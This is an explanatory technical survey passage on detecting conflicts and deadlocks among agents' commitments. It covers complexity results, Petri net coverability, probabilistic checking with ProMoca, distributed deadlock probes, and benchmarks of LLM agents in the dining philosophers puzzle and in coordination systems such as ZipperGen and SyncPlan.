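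A solver can also help an agent choose which commitments to break. *Commitment Management Through Constraint Reification*, by Chalmers, Preece and colleagues, deals with groups of cooperating agents whose existing commitments differ in value. Reification gives a constraint a true-or-false variable that records whether a solution satisfies it. The solver can then find schedules that break some commitments, and an agent can compare how much value each schedule would lose.

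## How hard it is to find conflicts in advance

How long a conflict check takes depends mainly on how far ahead it has to look. The hotel's manager could ask three different things about the promises that its booking agent makes:

| Question | In the hotel's case |
|---|---|
| Do today's commitments conflict? | Alder and Birch have both paid. Are there enough rooms for both? |
| Could they conflict, depending on what other agents do? | Five airlines hold offers with different conditions. Is there a combination of payments that the hotel could not honour? |
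| Could any future sequence of actions produce a conflict? | The agent will keep receiving requests and making offers. Can it ever owe more rooms than it has? |

Computer scientists classify such problems by how fast the time or memory they require can grow with the length of the input. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. The class NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may take far longer. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast methods for all of them. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

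### Conflicts among today's commitments

Gaertner and colleagues point out that checking current norms for conflicts in pairs takes polynomial time. Their program compares every obligation with every prohibition in the same activity, such as payment or delivery. With 100 obligations and 100 prohibitions, it makes 10,000 comparisons, each taking time proportional to the length of the two norms.

That result does not extend to group conflicts. If a promise can be any true-or-false formula, as in the Boolean games of De Clercq and colleagues, deciding whether a debtor can keep all its promises at once is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. So even a check that covers only today can be slow, depending on the kinds of promise it handles.

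### What the other agents might do

De Clercq and colleagues proved that checking whether one debtor's conditional commitments are consistent is Π₂ᴾ-complete. The class Π₂ᴾ contains problems of the form "for every X, is there a Y such that a quickly checkable condition holds?" Here X is a combination of antecedents that the other agents can bring about, and Y is an action by the debtor that fulfils everything it then owes.

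Checking in advance whether an agent's promises could conflict is probably harder than an NP-complete problem, because neither a yes nor a no comes with a short proof. Suppose Charlie, who rents out one car, has 20 offers open. To prove that he can keep his promises whichever customers pay, he might need a separate calendar for each combination of paying customers, and there can be over a million combinations. Someone who suspects a conflict can name one combination that Charlie can't serve, but must then prove that no calendar works for those customers, which may also take a long search.

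The extra difficulty comes from antecedents that exclude one another. If all the antecedents can hold together, one run of a solver is enough, so the problem is only NP-complete. With conditions such as "if Alder has missed its deadline", one run is no longer enough. Such conditions let the hotel safely make a second offer to Birch, so they can prevent conflicts but also make checking for them harder. One fallback offer adds little work, but dozens of interlocking ones could add a lot.

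### Searching every possible future

De Clercq and colleagues consider a fixed set of promises. To find out whether an agent could later make promises that conflict, an engineer can use model checking, which explores the states that a design can reach. Bentahar, El-Menshawy and colleagues (2012), in *Communicative Commitments*, worked out what this costs for a logic that can express statements about commitments and their fulfilment. They obtained two results:

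- On an explicit model, which lists every joint state of the agents, the problem is P-complete. The time is proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the property.
- On a concurrent program, which describes each agent separately, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

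The property to check is the same in both cases, but the concurrent program is a much shorter input. Ten agents with ten states each need only 100 state descriptions, but can have up to 10 billion joint states. Engineers describe the individual agents rather than list their joint states, so the PSPACE result is more relevant to them.

Bentahar and colleagues tested their program on a car insurer's claims process, with agents for the insurer, the policy holder, the call centre, the repairer, an assessor and an inspector. One of the properties was that a valid claim never leaves the policy holder without a commitment from the repairer. They then increased the number of agents:

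| Agents | Reachable states | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 41 | 1 second | 11 MB |
| 24 | 2.7 million | 49 seconds | 47 MB |
| 48 | 6.9 trillion | 14,477 seconds (about 4 hours) | 132 MB |

The program could handle trillions of states because it stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs in which many states share the same nodes. Four hours is acceptable for testing a design before release but far too long for an agent that has to answer an airline.

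These experiments did not test for conflicting commitments. The logic can express the property that the hotel never owes the same rooms to both Alder and Birch, so an engineer could add it. But the logic cannot represent a conflict between two promises to the same creditor, because one of its axioms requires a debtor's commitments to any one creditor to be consistent. If the hotel promised Alder in one message that breakfast starts at six and in another that it never starts before seven, the model would have no state in which both commitments hold. The axiom is reasonable for describing well-behaved agents, but it prevents a checker from finding some of the conflicts it should find.

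### The Petri net argument

Gaertner and colleagues argued in 2007 that conflicts must be detected at run time. They reasoned that checking every possible future at design time amounts to solving reachability in a Petri net, and that this problem is intractable.

A Petri net is a model of processes that run at the same time. It has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. In Gaertner and colleagues' translation, each activity is a place, each norm in force is a token, and each rule that carries a norm from one activity to another is a transition. The translation uses coloured Petri nets, in which tokens carry data such as names and quantities.

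In one of their examples, a client called Jules has to pay £400 for 350 kg of copper, and a norm in the delivery activity forbids Rod, the warehouse manager, to deliver anything to Jules. These norms don't conflict yet, but under another rule the warehouse manager must deliver once a client has paid. Jules's payment therefore creates an obligation to deliver the copper in the delivery activity, where the ban is already in force. A check of the current norms would not find the conflict until Jules had paid.

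Finding a conflict in advance is a coverability problem. *Coverability in VASS Revisited* (Künnemann, Mazowiecki and colleagues, 2023) defines this as deciding whether a system can reach a state with at least a given number of tokens in each place. A conflict fits the definition because it requires only that an obligation and a matching prohibition be in the same place, whatever other tokens are around. Overbooking fits too, since the hotel has a problem if it owes 21 rooms or more. Reachability is stricter, because the net must arrive at one exact arrangement of tokens.

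Finding conflicts in advance is intractable in the worst case, but Gaertner and colleagues give the wrong complexity. They cite a 1989 survey for the claim that reachability in ordinary Petri nets is NP-complete. Richard Lipton had already shown in 1976 that it is at least as hard as any problem in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. EXPSPACE is provably larger than NP, so reachability cannot be NP-complete. Czerwiński and Orlikowski (2021), in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete*, mention an NP-complete special case with one counter, but the general problem is much harder.

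Czerwiński and Orlikowski, and independently Jérôme Leroux, settled how hard reachability is. The problem is Ackermann-complete, so the resources needed to solve it can grow like the Ackermann function. In Czerwiński and Orlikowski's version, this function is 16 at n = 3 and a tower of 65,536 twos at n = 4, each the exponent of the one below. *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026) still treats the general question as settled, although a gap remains for systems with a fixed number of counters.

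Conflict detection in ordinary Petri nets requires only a coverability check. Coverability is EXPSPACE-complete, so detecting conflicts is much harder than Gaertner and colleagues thought, though much easier than deciding reachability.

Coloured nets, whose tokens carry data, are equivalent to ordinary nets if each piece of data comes from a finite list, because an engineer can replace a place with several places, one for each possible value. Gaertner and colleagues call the two kinds of net "functionally identical", but this is false if the values have no limit and the rules can calculate with them. For example, a token could carry two whole numbers, and transitions could add one to a number, subtract one, or fire only if a number is zero. Such a net is a counter machine, which can carry out any computation. Coverability for these machines is undecidable, meaning that no program can give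 the right answer in every case.

This can happen in Gaertner and colleagues' norm language because its terms can nest to any depth, so a rule can count by adding or removing one layer at a time. An engineer can avoid the problem by setting limits, such as 20 rooms, 50 airlines and prices from a fixed list. If the number of tokens in each place is also limited, the net has finitely many states and the question is again in PSPACE.

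### Does hardness mean waiting until run time?

The corrections make the problem harder than Gaertner and colleagues believed, but their conclusion still does not follow. A worst-case result means that every method will be slow on some nets, which may not include the net for a hotel's booking protocol.

Künnemann and colleagues note that many coverability programs "work well in practice" despite the high complexity. These programs typically work backwards. In the copper example, a program would start with the conflict, an obligation to deliver alongside a ban on delivering, and find the states one step earlier, in which the ban is in force and Jules is about to pay. It can keep only the smallest such states, because extra tokens never stop a transition from firing. It can also discard any state that is unreachable in a looser model of the net, since the looser model allows everything the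 real net does and possibly more.

The worst cases also involve very long histories. Künnemann and colleagues show that if a net of size n with d counters can reach a target, it can do so in at most $n^{2^{O(d)}}$ steps, and for some nets the shortest route is about that long. But the hotel's agent might exchange only 200 messages about tonight's rooms. Deciding whether a conflict can occur within 200 steps is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed route to a conflict by replaying it.

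An engineer can sometimes avoid the search. Suppose the agent keeps a count of uncommitted rooms, makes an offer only if the count is high enough, and subtracts the offered rooms at the same time. Promised rooms and uncommitted rooms then always add up to 20. The engineer can prove this by checking that each kind of message preserves the total, without examining sequences of messages. The proof covers only offers that go through the counter, so it would not cover an agent that could also write to Birch directly.

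Run-time checks are still necessary because nobody knows the day's requests and free rooms in advance, not because the problem is hard. Gaertner and colleagues' run-time algorithm is fast because it only checks whether a new norm conflicts with the norms already in force, which is an easier problem. In the copper example, it would find the conflict only after Jules had paid.

### Easy and hard promises

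Agents can also make checking easier by limiting the kinds of promises they make. Suppose every customer wants Charlie's car for one full day within some range of dates. Charlie can then use a method called earliest deadline first to check quickly whether he can serve them all. Each day, he gives the car to the waiting customer whose range ends soonest, out of those whose range has begun.

| Customer | Acceptable days | Day assigned |
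|---|---|---|
| Sally | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| Linus | 1 | 1 |
| Marcie | 2 | 2 |
| Nora | 2 to 4 | 4 |

If a customer's range ends before they get the car, no other schedule would have worked either, because Charlie can turn any workable schedule into the one the method produces. He does this by swapping two customers whenever the one with the later deadline is served while the one with the earlier deadline is waiting. After the swap, the customer with the earlier deadline gets the car sooner, and the other still gets it within their range.

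Charlie can also give a simple explanation to a customer who is turned away. If Omar asks for day 3 or day 4, five customers would need the car within days 1 to 4, which is only four days. For one-day rentals of a single car, a conflict exists exactly when some stretch of days contains the complete ranges of more customers than it has days. A computer can check thousands of rentals this way in well under a second. Earliest deadline first also works for the hotel's 20 identical rooms if each guest needs one room for one night, since the hotel can serve the 20 most urgent guests each night.

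The problem becomes much harder if the rentals have different lengths and each customer needs consecutive days. It is then strongly NP-complete, which means it stays NP-complete even if all the numbers are small. Suppose Charlie's car is free on days 1 to 20 and days 22 to 41, with an inspection on day 21. Six customers want it for 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9 days, at any time in that period. The rentals add up to 40 days, which is exactly how many days the car is free.

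Charlie still cannot serve them all. Four rentals would take at least 24 days, so each 20-day stretch can hold at most three. To serve everyone, he would have to fit exactly three rentals totalling 20 days into each stretch. The 9-day rental would need two partners totalling 11 days, but even the two shortest total 12. If the lengths were 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 7, he could put 6 + 7 + 7 in each stretch and serve everyone.

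With two stretches, Charlie can work this out by hand. With 50 stretches and 150 rentals, he would face the 3-partition problem, which is strongly NP-complete. The check would be easy again if customers accepted their days in separate pieces, because earliest deadline first also works for rentals that he can interrupt. Few people renting a car for a holiday would accept this, but a factory renting time on a machine might.

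### What solvers manage in practice

An NP-complete problem can still be easy to solve in most practical cases. Many solvers record the cause of each contradiction they find to avoid repeating the same mistake. These solvers routinely handle industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, but they fail on some much smaller ones.

How an engineer writes the problem can determine whether a solver finds a conflict in a reasonable time. Suppose the hotel has 20 rooms and has promised a room each to 21 guests. An engineer could use a true-or-false variable for each pair of guest and room, such as "guest 7 is in room 12", and state that no two guests share a room. A basic satisfiability solver may run practically forever on this version, because it keeps trying new arrangements without counting the guests. With a single constraint that the number of occupied rooms cannot exceed 20,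 the solver finds the conflict immediately.

An agent can also make safe promises without always knowing whether a request causes a conflict. If its solver finds a schedule that includes the new request, that schedule proves the agent can accept. If the solver finds nothing within two seconds, there may or may not be a conflict, but the agent can decline. It may lose some business this way, but it will not add a promise it has no way of keeping.

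The agent can use the same caution to avoid the harder problem of conditional commitments. It can assume that every customer will meet their condition and look for one schedule that serves them all. If it finds one, its commitments are consistent. However, it will sometimes turn down a safe offer, such as a fallback for Birch that applies only if Alder does not pay. An engineer could handle a few such fallbacks separately.

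### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the limits of solvers, was disproved in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas made of clauses with up to three variables each. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables n, at a rate of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal research version of the company's Claude model discovered the algorithm, and the proof has been formalized in the proof-checking language Lean. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier.

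The refutation removes the support for lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, including one for coverability. Künnemann and colleagues had shown that, if the hypothesis held, no deterministic algorithm could solve coverability in $n^{2^{o(d)}}$ time, where the upper exponent grows more slowly than the number of counters d. That may still be true, but it now needs a different proof. The refutation does not affect the EXPSPACE-completeness of coverability, the Ackermann-completeness of reachability, or the NP-, Π₂ᴾ- and PSPACE-completeness results for commitments, because none of them depended on the hypothesis. P versus NP remains open.

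The new algorithms will not speed up Charlie's solver. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input larger than that.

### How likely an agent is to keep its promises

A schedule shows that an agent can keep its promises, but not how likely it is to do so. *PROMOCA* (Günay, Liu and Zhang, 2016) presents a program that calculates this probability. An engineer describes an agent's commitments, how it behaves, and what it believes about the behaviour of others, including probabilities. ProMoca builds a model of the states that can follow and calculates the probability that the agent fulfils each commitment. If the model leaves a choice open, ProMoca uses the option that makes fulfilment least likely.

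In one example, an engine manufacturer has promised to service an airline's engines, but can do so only if a supplier delivers parts on time, which it believes will happen with probability 0.9. The manufacturer passes if the test requires a probability of at least 0.8, and fails if the test requires 0.95. A weaker version of the test also accepts commitments that an agent breaks and then compensates for, which would suit an airline that overbooks on purpose.

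ProMoca's running time depends heavily on how the commitments are connected. It checked 100 insurance claims, handled one after another, in 0.087 seconds, and ten simultaneous sales under the NetBill protocol in 0.31 seconds. The general-purpose checker PRISM took 32 seconds for the same ten sales. The engine contract took ProMoca much longer because a missed service in one month makes a failure in later months more likely. With the suppliers included, checking seven months took 17 seconds, eight took 86 and nine took 366. If each further month also multiplied the time by four or five, a full year would take roughly ten hours.

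ProMoca could help when the hotel offers the same rooms to two airlines because few offers lead to a sale. If each airline accepts one offer in ten, independently of the other, both will accept one time in a hundred. But fog strands both airlines' passengers at once, so when Alder needs the rooms, Birch probably does too, and the real risk could be close to one in ten. ProMoca cannot correct for this by itself, because it uses the probabilities that the engineer enters.

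The formal definition of the test also has a weakness. Günay and colleagues describe the test as the probability that a commitment is fulfilled once it has become active, but their formula counts every run in which the commitment never becomes active as a success. Suppose Alder pays in one run out of ten, and the hotel then always fails to provide the rooms. The formula gives a probability of 0.9, which would pass a threshold of 0.8. To find out whether Alder can rely on it, the hotel should calculate the probability only over the runs in which Alder pays.

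ProMoca tests each commitment separately, so it can miss a conflict. Suppose ten customers have each paid for a car, but Charlie has only nine cars and chooses at random which customer won't get one. Each customer has a 0.9 chance of getting a car, so every commitment passes a threshold of 0.8, even though Charlie is certain to break one of them. An earlier method, described in *Automated Analysis of Commitment Protocols Using Probabilistic Model Checking* (Günay, Song and colleagues, 2015), avoids this mistake. An agent uses it at run time to decide whether to join a protocol. One of its tests is based on the probability that the agent will finish with all its commitments either fulfilled or expired, which is zero for Charlie's ten customers.

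## Deadlock among commitments that do not conflict

Agents can also fail when their promises are entirely compatible. Suppose a seller will deliver a bicycle once the buyer has paid, and the buyer will pay once the bicycle has arrived:

C(seller, buyer, paid, delivered)
C(buyer, seller, delivered, paid)

Suppose a seller commits to hand over a bicycle once the buyer pays, and the buyer commits to pay once the seller hands over the bicycle. A solver finds no conflict, because both agents keep their commitments if they exchange the bicycle and the money. But each agent waits for the other to go first, so the exchange never happens. Neither has violated its commitment, because neither condition has been met. If the offers have deadlines, they expire.

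This is a deadlock, in which each agent in a circle waits for another, so none can proceed. Unlike agents whose promises conflict, the seller and the buyer could keep every promise, but neither acts first.

The commitments alone do not force anyone to wait. The seller may deliver before the buyer pays, and holds back only because delivering first is risky. *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession* (Yolum and Singh, 2007) studies the trade-off between committing too readily, which may leave an agent with nothing in return, and being too cautious, which can lead to deadlock. Its remedy adapts monotonic concession, negotiation in which the parties make successively more generous offers. For example, the seller could accept the risk that the buyer will not pay, and offer to deliver once the buyer has promised to pay on delivery. The buyer has already promised that, so the seller now owes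 the bicycle, and the buyer will owe the money once it arrives.

A program that reads the agents' messages can therefore detect that a deadlock is possible. Whether the deadlock happens depends on how cautious the agents are, which they may not reveal.

### Four conditions and a graph

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, gave four conditions for deadlock among programs that share resources. They apply equally well to two tour operators who each need a coach and a guide for the same day, in a town that has one of each:

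| Condition | The tour operators |
|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion: only one agent at a time can use a resource | The coach and the guide can each serve only one tour |
| Hold and wait: an agent keeps what it has while waiting for more | One operator has booked the coach and wants the guide, and the other has booked the guide and wants the coach |
| No preemption: nobody can take a resource from its holder | Neither operator can cancel the other's booking |
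| Circular wait: the agents wait for one another in a closed chain | Each operator waits for what the other has |

A deadlock requires all four conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it. The town could require operators to book the coach and the guide together, or to give up one if they can't get the other. Under the second rule, both operators might give up their bookings, book the same things again, and get stuck again. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on transport robots, calls this kind of loop oscillation. It also distinguishes deadlock from livelock, in which agents keep acting but make no progress.

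The usual tool for finding a circular wait is the wait-for graph, which Knapp, in *Deadlock Detection in Distributed Databases* (1987), describes for database transactions. The graph has a point for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to every agent it is waiting for. On the night of the fog, three agents might be waiting like this:

| Agent | Has promised to | Once | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
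| Hotel | hold rooms for Alder | the coach company confirms an arrival time | hotel → coach company |
| Coach company | confirm an arrival time | Alder pays the fare | coach company → Alder |
| Alder | pay the fare | the hotel holds the rooms | Alder → hotel |

The arrows lead from the hotel to the coach company, on to Alder and back to the hotel, so the three agents are deadlocked. No two of them are waiting for each other, so a program that checked only pairs of agents would miss the deadlock.

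A program can't draw the arrows without information about who can bring about each antecedent, which the notation for commitments doesn't include. "Alder pays the fare" names Alder, but "the fare has arrived" might depend on Alder, its bank or a travel agency. In the Boolean games of De Clercq and colleagues, exactly one agent controls each variable, so this problem doesn't arise. In other settings, someone has to supply the information or the program has to guess it. *STCLocker* (2025), which tests self-driving cars for deadlock, has to guess because the cars don't report what they are waiting for. It draws an arrow from one car to another if the first has stopped and its estimated intentions indicate that it is waiting for the second.

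Short circles are much easier to find, since two agents waiting for each other can discover the problem by talking. Knapp reports that in typical database applications more than 90% of the circles contain only two transactions. The share may be lower in trade, where a firm often buys from one partner and sells to another.

### Finding the circle without a central view

The hotel, the coach company and Alder may each know only what they themselves are waiting for. Chandy, Haas and Misra, in *Distributed Deadlock Detection* (1983), showed how they can find the circle without giving anyone the whole graph. They use short messages called probes, each of which names the agent that started the search, the sender and the receiver. The hotel's search would go like this:

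1. The hotel has waited for some time, so it sends the coach company the probe (hotel, hotel, coach company).
2. The coach company is also waiting, so it sends (hotel, coach company, Alder) to Alder.
3. Alder is waiting too, and sends (hotel, Alder, hotel) to the hotel.
4. The hotel receives a probe from its own search, which proves that it is waiting for itself.

If Alder had not been waiting, it would have discarded the probe and the search would have ended there. An agent that is waiting for several others sends a probe to each, but it forwards a given search only once. One search therefore uses at most one probe for each ordered pair of agents that communicate, or 90 probes if ten agents all deal with one another. The hotel can save messages by starting a search only after a long wait. The probes contain no prices or other terms, which could make the method acceptable to competing firms.

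Chandy and colleagues proved that this method finds every deadlock and never reports a false one, as long as messages arrive eventually and in the order sent. This was an achievement at the time, because several earlier methods were wrong despite having published proofs. The method also requires each waiting agent to know correctly whom it is waiting for and to pass the probes on. If a waiting agent crashes, another program has to pass them on for it.

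The guarantee against false alarms is weaker for commitments than for database transactions. Knapp notes that no method can rule out false alarms, known as phantom deadlocks, if transactions may abort spontaneously. Agents can similarly withdraw their offers. Suppose Alder passes on the hotel's probe and then finds rooms elsewhere. The hotel gets its probe back and reports a deadlock that no longer exists. It might then make an unnecessary concession, so it should first ask Alder whether the offer still stands.

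A slow agent is a different problem from deadlock. If the coach company is still calculating a route, it isn't waiting for anyone, even if the calculation never ends. Chandy and colleagues treat such an agent as active because no program can decide in every case whether a calculation will finish. An agent built on a language model would count as active for the same reason while it worked on an answer, and only a time limit would help if it never finished.

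### Waiting for any one of several agents

A circle proves a deadlock only if each agent needs everything it is waiting for. Suppose the hotel would also accept an arrival time from a taxi firm. The circle through the coach company and Alder is still there, but the taxi firm isn't waiting for anyone, so it can confirm a time. The hotel can then hold the rooms, and Alder can pay.

With such "any one of these" waits, a deadlock requires a knot. An agent is in a knot if every agent it can reach by following the arrows can also reach it. The hotel is not in a knot while the taxi firm is free, because no arrow leads back from the taxi firm. If the taxi firm also waits for Alder's payment, every route from the hotel leads back to the hotel, and all four agents are stuck.

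Chandy and colleagues have a second method for these cases, which uses queries and replies. The hotel sends queries to the coach company and the taxi firm. A waiting agent passes its first query on to everyone it is waiting for, and replies only after all of them have replied. If another query from the same search reaches it while it is still waiting, it replies at once. An active agent never replies. The hotel concludes that it is deadlocked only if it gets a reply to every query it sent.

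In the example, the coach company queries Alder, and Alder queries the hotel. The hotel is still waiting, so it replies to Alder, Alder replies to the coach company, and the coach company replies to the hotel. The taxi firm is free and stays silent, so the hotel has one reply out of two and reports nothing. If the taxi firm were waiting for Alder, it would query Alder, get a reply at once, and reply to the hotel. The hotel would then have both replies and would report a deadlock.

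Real deals often mix the two kinds of wait. The hotel might need a caterer and either a coach or a taxi. Knapp finds no familiar graph pattern that corresponds to deadlock in these mixed cases. A program can find such deadlocks by repeating the test for "any one of these" waits, but this is generally inefficient, and researchers have developed faster special methods.

### Language models at the philosophers' table

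These methods assume that agents get into deadlocks, but they don't specify how often. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measures how often LLM agents deadlock using the dining philosophers, a puzzle from Edsger Dijkstra's work in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

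In DPBench, copies of one model play all the philosophers. At each step, a philosopher can take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. One that holds both forks eats and then puts them down automatically. A run lasts at most 30 steps. The philosophers either act all at once or take turns, so that each sees what the previous one did. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested five models and a player that chose its actions at random. With five philosophers and no messages, the deadlock rates were:

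| Player | Runs per mode | All at once | 95% interval | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0% |

No model did better than random play when all the philosophers acted at once. Random players have an advantage because they rarely all make the same choice, whereas copies of one model with the same instructions and the same view of the table tend to. Agents from different firms that use different models may therefore deadlock less often than these copies did.

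Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to help Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the highest rate. All the philosophers still acted at once:

| Change | Runs | Deadlock rate | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds | 20 | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds | 20 | 5.0% | 0.532 |
| Prompt without a stated goal | 20 | 100% | 0 |
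| Prompt to predict the neighbours' actions | 20 | 5.0% | 0.585 |
| Prompt to wait a turn or two at times | 20 | 0% | 0.275 |
| Prompt with a fixed grab order | 20 | 0% | 0.733 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85.0% | 0.146 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90.0% | 0.272 |
| Memory of three steps and one round of messages | 20 | 80.0% | 0.168 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10.0% | 1.111 |

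One round of messages hardly helped, probably because all the philosophers announce their plans at the same time and then must act without knowing how the others will respond. Three rounds let them settle who goes first, but take four to five times as many model calls.

The grab order used fewer resources and produced more meals. Philosophers with even numbers take the right fork first, and those with odd numbers take the left. All five can get stuck only if they are all holding the fork on the same side, which this rule prevents. The model was given the rule and only had to follow it.

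In the runs with three rounds, the philosophers' stated intentions matched their actions 76.2% of the time. Some mismatches may have occurred because a philosopher changed plans during the discussion, which is meant to allow such changes. Still, a program that treated every "I will take the left fork" as a commitment would often be wrong about what the philosopher did next.

### How far the results reach

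The samples are small, so even with no deadlocks in 20 runs, the true rate could be as high as 16%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested most of the changes only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models have since superseded all five models tested. Their results show that the model also affects the outcome, although they conclude that the protocol determines it and not the model's capability. Under the same protocol, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, and the confidence intervals are far apart.

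The lower deadlock rate with ten philosophers could occur even if larger groups coordinate no better, because DPBench reports a deadlock only when every fork is taken and nobody holds two. All ten philosophers therefore have to get stuck together. If each philosopher had a 90% chance of taking the left fork at the start, independently of the others, a group of five would all do so 59% of the time, and a group of ten 35% of the time. Only the full circle can deadlock at a round table, but in a market two of ten agents can be stuck while the other eight keep trading.

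The test also counts some situations that are not permanent, because a philosopher can still release its fork after the test reports a deadlock. This may be why Grok 4.1's groups ate almost as much per step as GPT-5.2's (0.437 meals against 0.446) despite deadlocking nearly three times as often.

The results for taking turns are harder to interpret, because DPBench also counts a run as deadlocked if time runs out before every philosopher has eaten enough. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute Claude Opus 4.5's 60% deadlock rate to such runs, in which it waited too often. But Gemini 2.5 Flash had no deadlocks, even though it averaged 0.057 meals per step, less than Claude's 0.078. At Gemini's rate, five philosophers would eat fewer than two meals between them in 30 steps, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that everyone must have eaten. A deadlock rate of 0% here does not mean that the philosophers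 coordinated well.

### Fixing the order in advance

The grab order worked because someone had designed a protocol that cannot deadlock, and the model followed it. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) turns this idea into a programming method. A message sequence chart is a diagram with a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them. An engineer using the paper's system, ZipperGen, writes one workflow for all the agents, and a program derives each agent's part from it.

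For the bicycle, the workflow might be "the seller delivers to the buyer, then the buyer pays the seller". The seller's part is to send the bicycle, then wait for the money, and the buyer's part is to wait for the bicycle, then send the money. A workflow cannot produce two parts that each begin by waiting for the other, because the engineer writes each exchange as a single step that includes both sending and receiving, and has to put these steps in order.

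Choices are harder, because an agent may not know which messages to expect. In one of the paper's examples, a planner decides whether a human should review its plan, and the agent that later combines the review with the results has to know whether a review is coming. ZipperGen therefore assigns each choice and each loop to a single agent, which tells the others involved what it decided.

Bollig and colleagues proved that any partial run of the resulting programs can be extended to a complete one, and checked the proof in Lean. The proof treats each model call as a step with an unpredictable result, so it holds whatever the models return. However, it assumes that every call returns a result and that every loop ends. If the buyer's model never returns a result, the seller waits forever.

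A language model can also write the workflow. Bollig and colleagues asked six older models to divide a calculation among three calculator agents, with ten runs per model and up to eight attempts per run. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on the first attempt in all ten runs, but only six of the workflows gave the right answer because the other four mishandled a division by zero. GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models never wrote a valid workflow. ZipperGen rejects invalid workflows before they run, but a valid workflow can still produce the wrong result, even though it does not deadlock.

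*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a system that prevents circular waits without fixing the order of events. When one agent starts waiting for another, the system wakes the other agent and cancels any wait it was in. If the buyer starts waiting for the seller, the seller has to decide again what to do. If the seller chooses to wait for the buyer again, the system wakes the buyer, and the two could repeat this indefinitely, in a livelock instead of a deadlock.

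### Checking for circles as the agents act

*SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows deadlocks to arise and deals with them during execution. A central language model writes a list of actions for each agent in a game. These actions can include waiting for another agent to start or finish a step, or for something in the game to reach a certain state, such as a pot being full.

Before an agent starts waiting for another, SyncPlan follows the chain of waits from that other agent. If the chain leads back to the first agent, the new wait would complete a circle, so the central model writes a new plan. The check is fast because each agent usually waits for at most one other. In one kitchen game, two cooks need to cross the same tile and each ends up waiting for the other. SyncPlan detects the circle, and the new plan has one cook go first.

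The check covers only cases where an agent is waiting for another agent. Suppose one cook is waiting for the pot to be full, while the cook who should fill it is waiting for the first cook to finish a step. Both are stuck, but the graph has only one arrow, because the first cook is waiting for the pot and not for a specific cook. This is the same gap as with "the fare has arrived". SyncPlan leaves such cases to a time limit or to a small trained model that estimates whether the plan is out of date.

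In the standard kitchen game, SyncPlan completed 96.1% of tasks in about 5 seconds of running time, while the best competing language-model coordinator completed 91.3% in about 38 minutes. When You and colleagues disrupted the same kitchen, for instance by making a cook drop an onion, the completion rates were 93.0% and 71.5%. They did not test SyncPlan without its deadlock check, so it is unclear how much the check contributed.

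ZipperGen and SyncPlan both assume one author can write instructions for all the agents. In ZipperGen, an engineer or a planning model writes the workflow before it starts, and each agent runs a part derived from it. In SyncPlan, the author must also see what every agent is doing and be able to replace any agent's plan at any moment. A firm has that power over its own agents, and a marketplace could require its members to follow a workflow. But no one can replace the plans of both Alder's agent and the hotel's.

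Probes require less of independent agents, which only have to pass on short messages honestly. They can show that the hotel, the coach company and Alder are deadlocked, but not which of them should give way. A database system would break the deadlock by cancelling one of the transactions. With independent firms, one has to go first and accept the risk, unless they have agreed in advance on someone who can decide for them.

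## Whether language-model agents notice their own conflicting commitments

An agent should find conflicts among its own promises the easiest to avoid, because none of those promises are hidden from it. The hotel's agent wrote to both Alder and Birch, so its own messages show that it promised the same 20 rooms twice. To handle this well, it has to notice that a new promise clashes with an old one, then weigh the two and decide which to keep, change or cancel. LLM agents often fail to notice the conflict, but once they see it, they can weigh it sensibly, at least when the stakes are stated in money.

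### A rental shop run for 200 days

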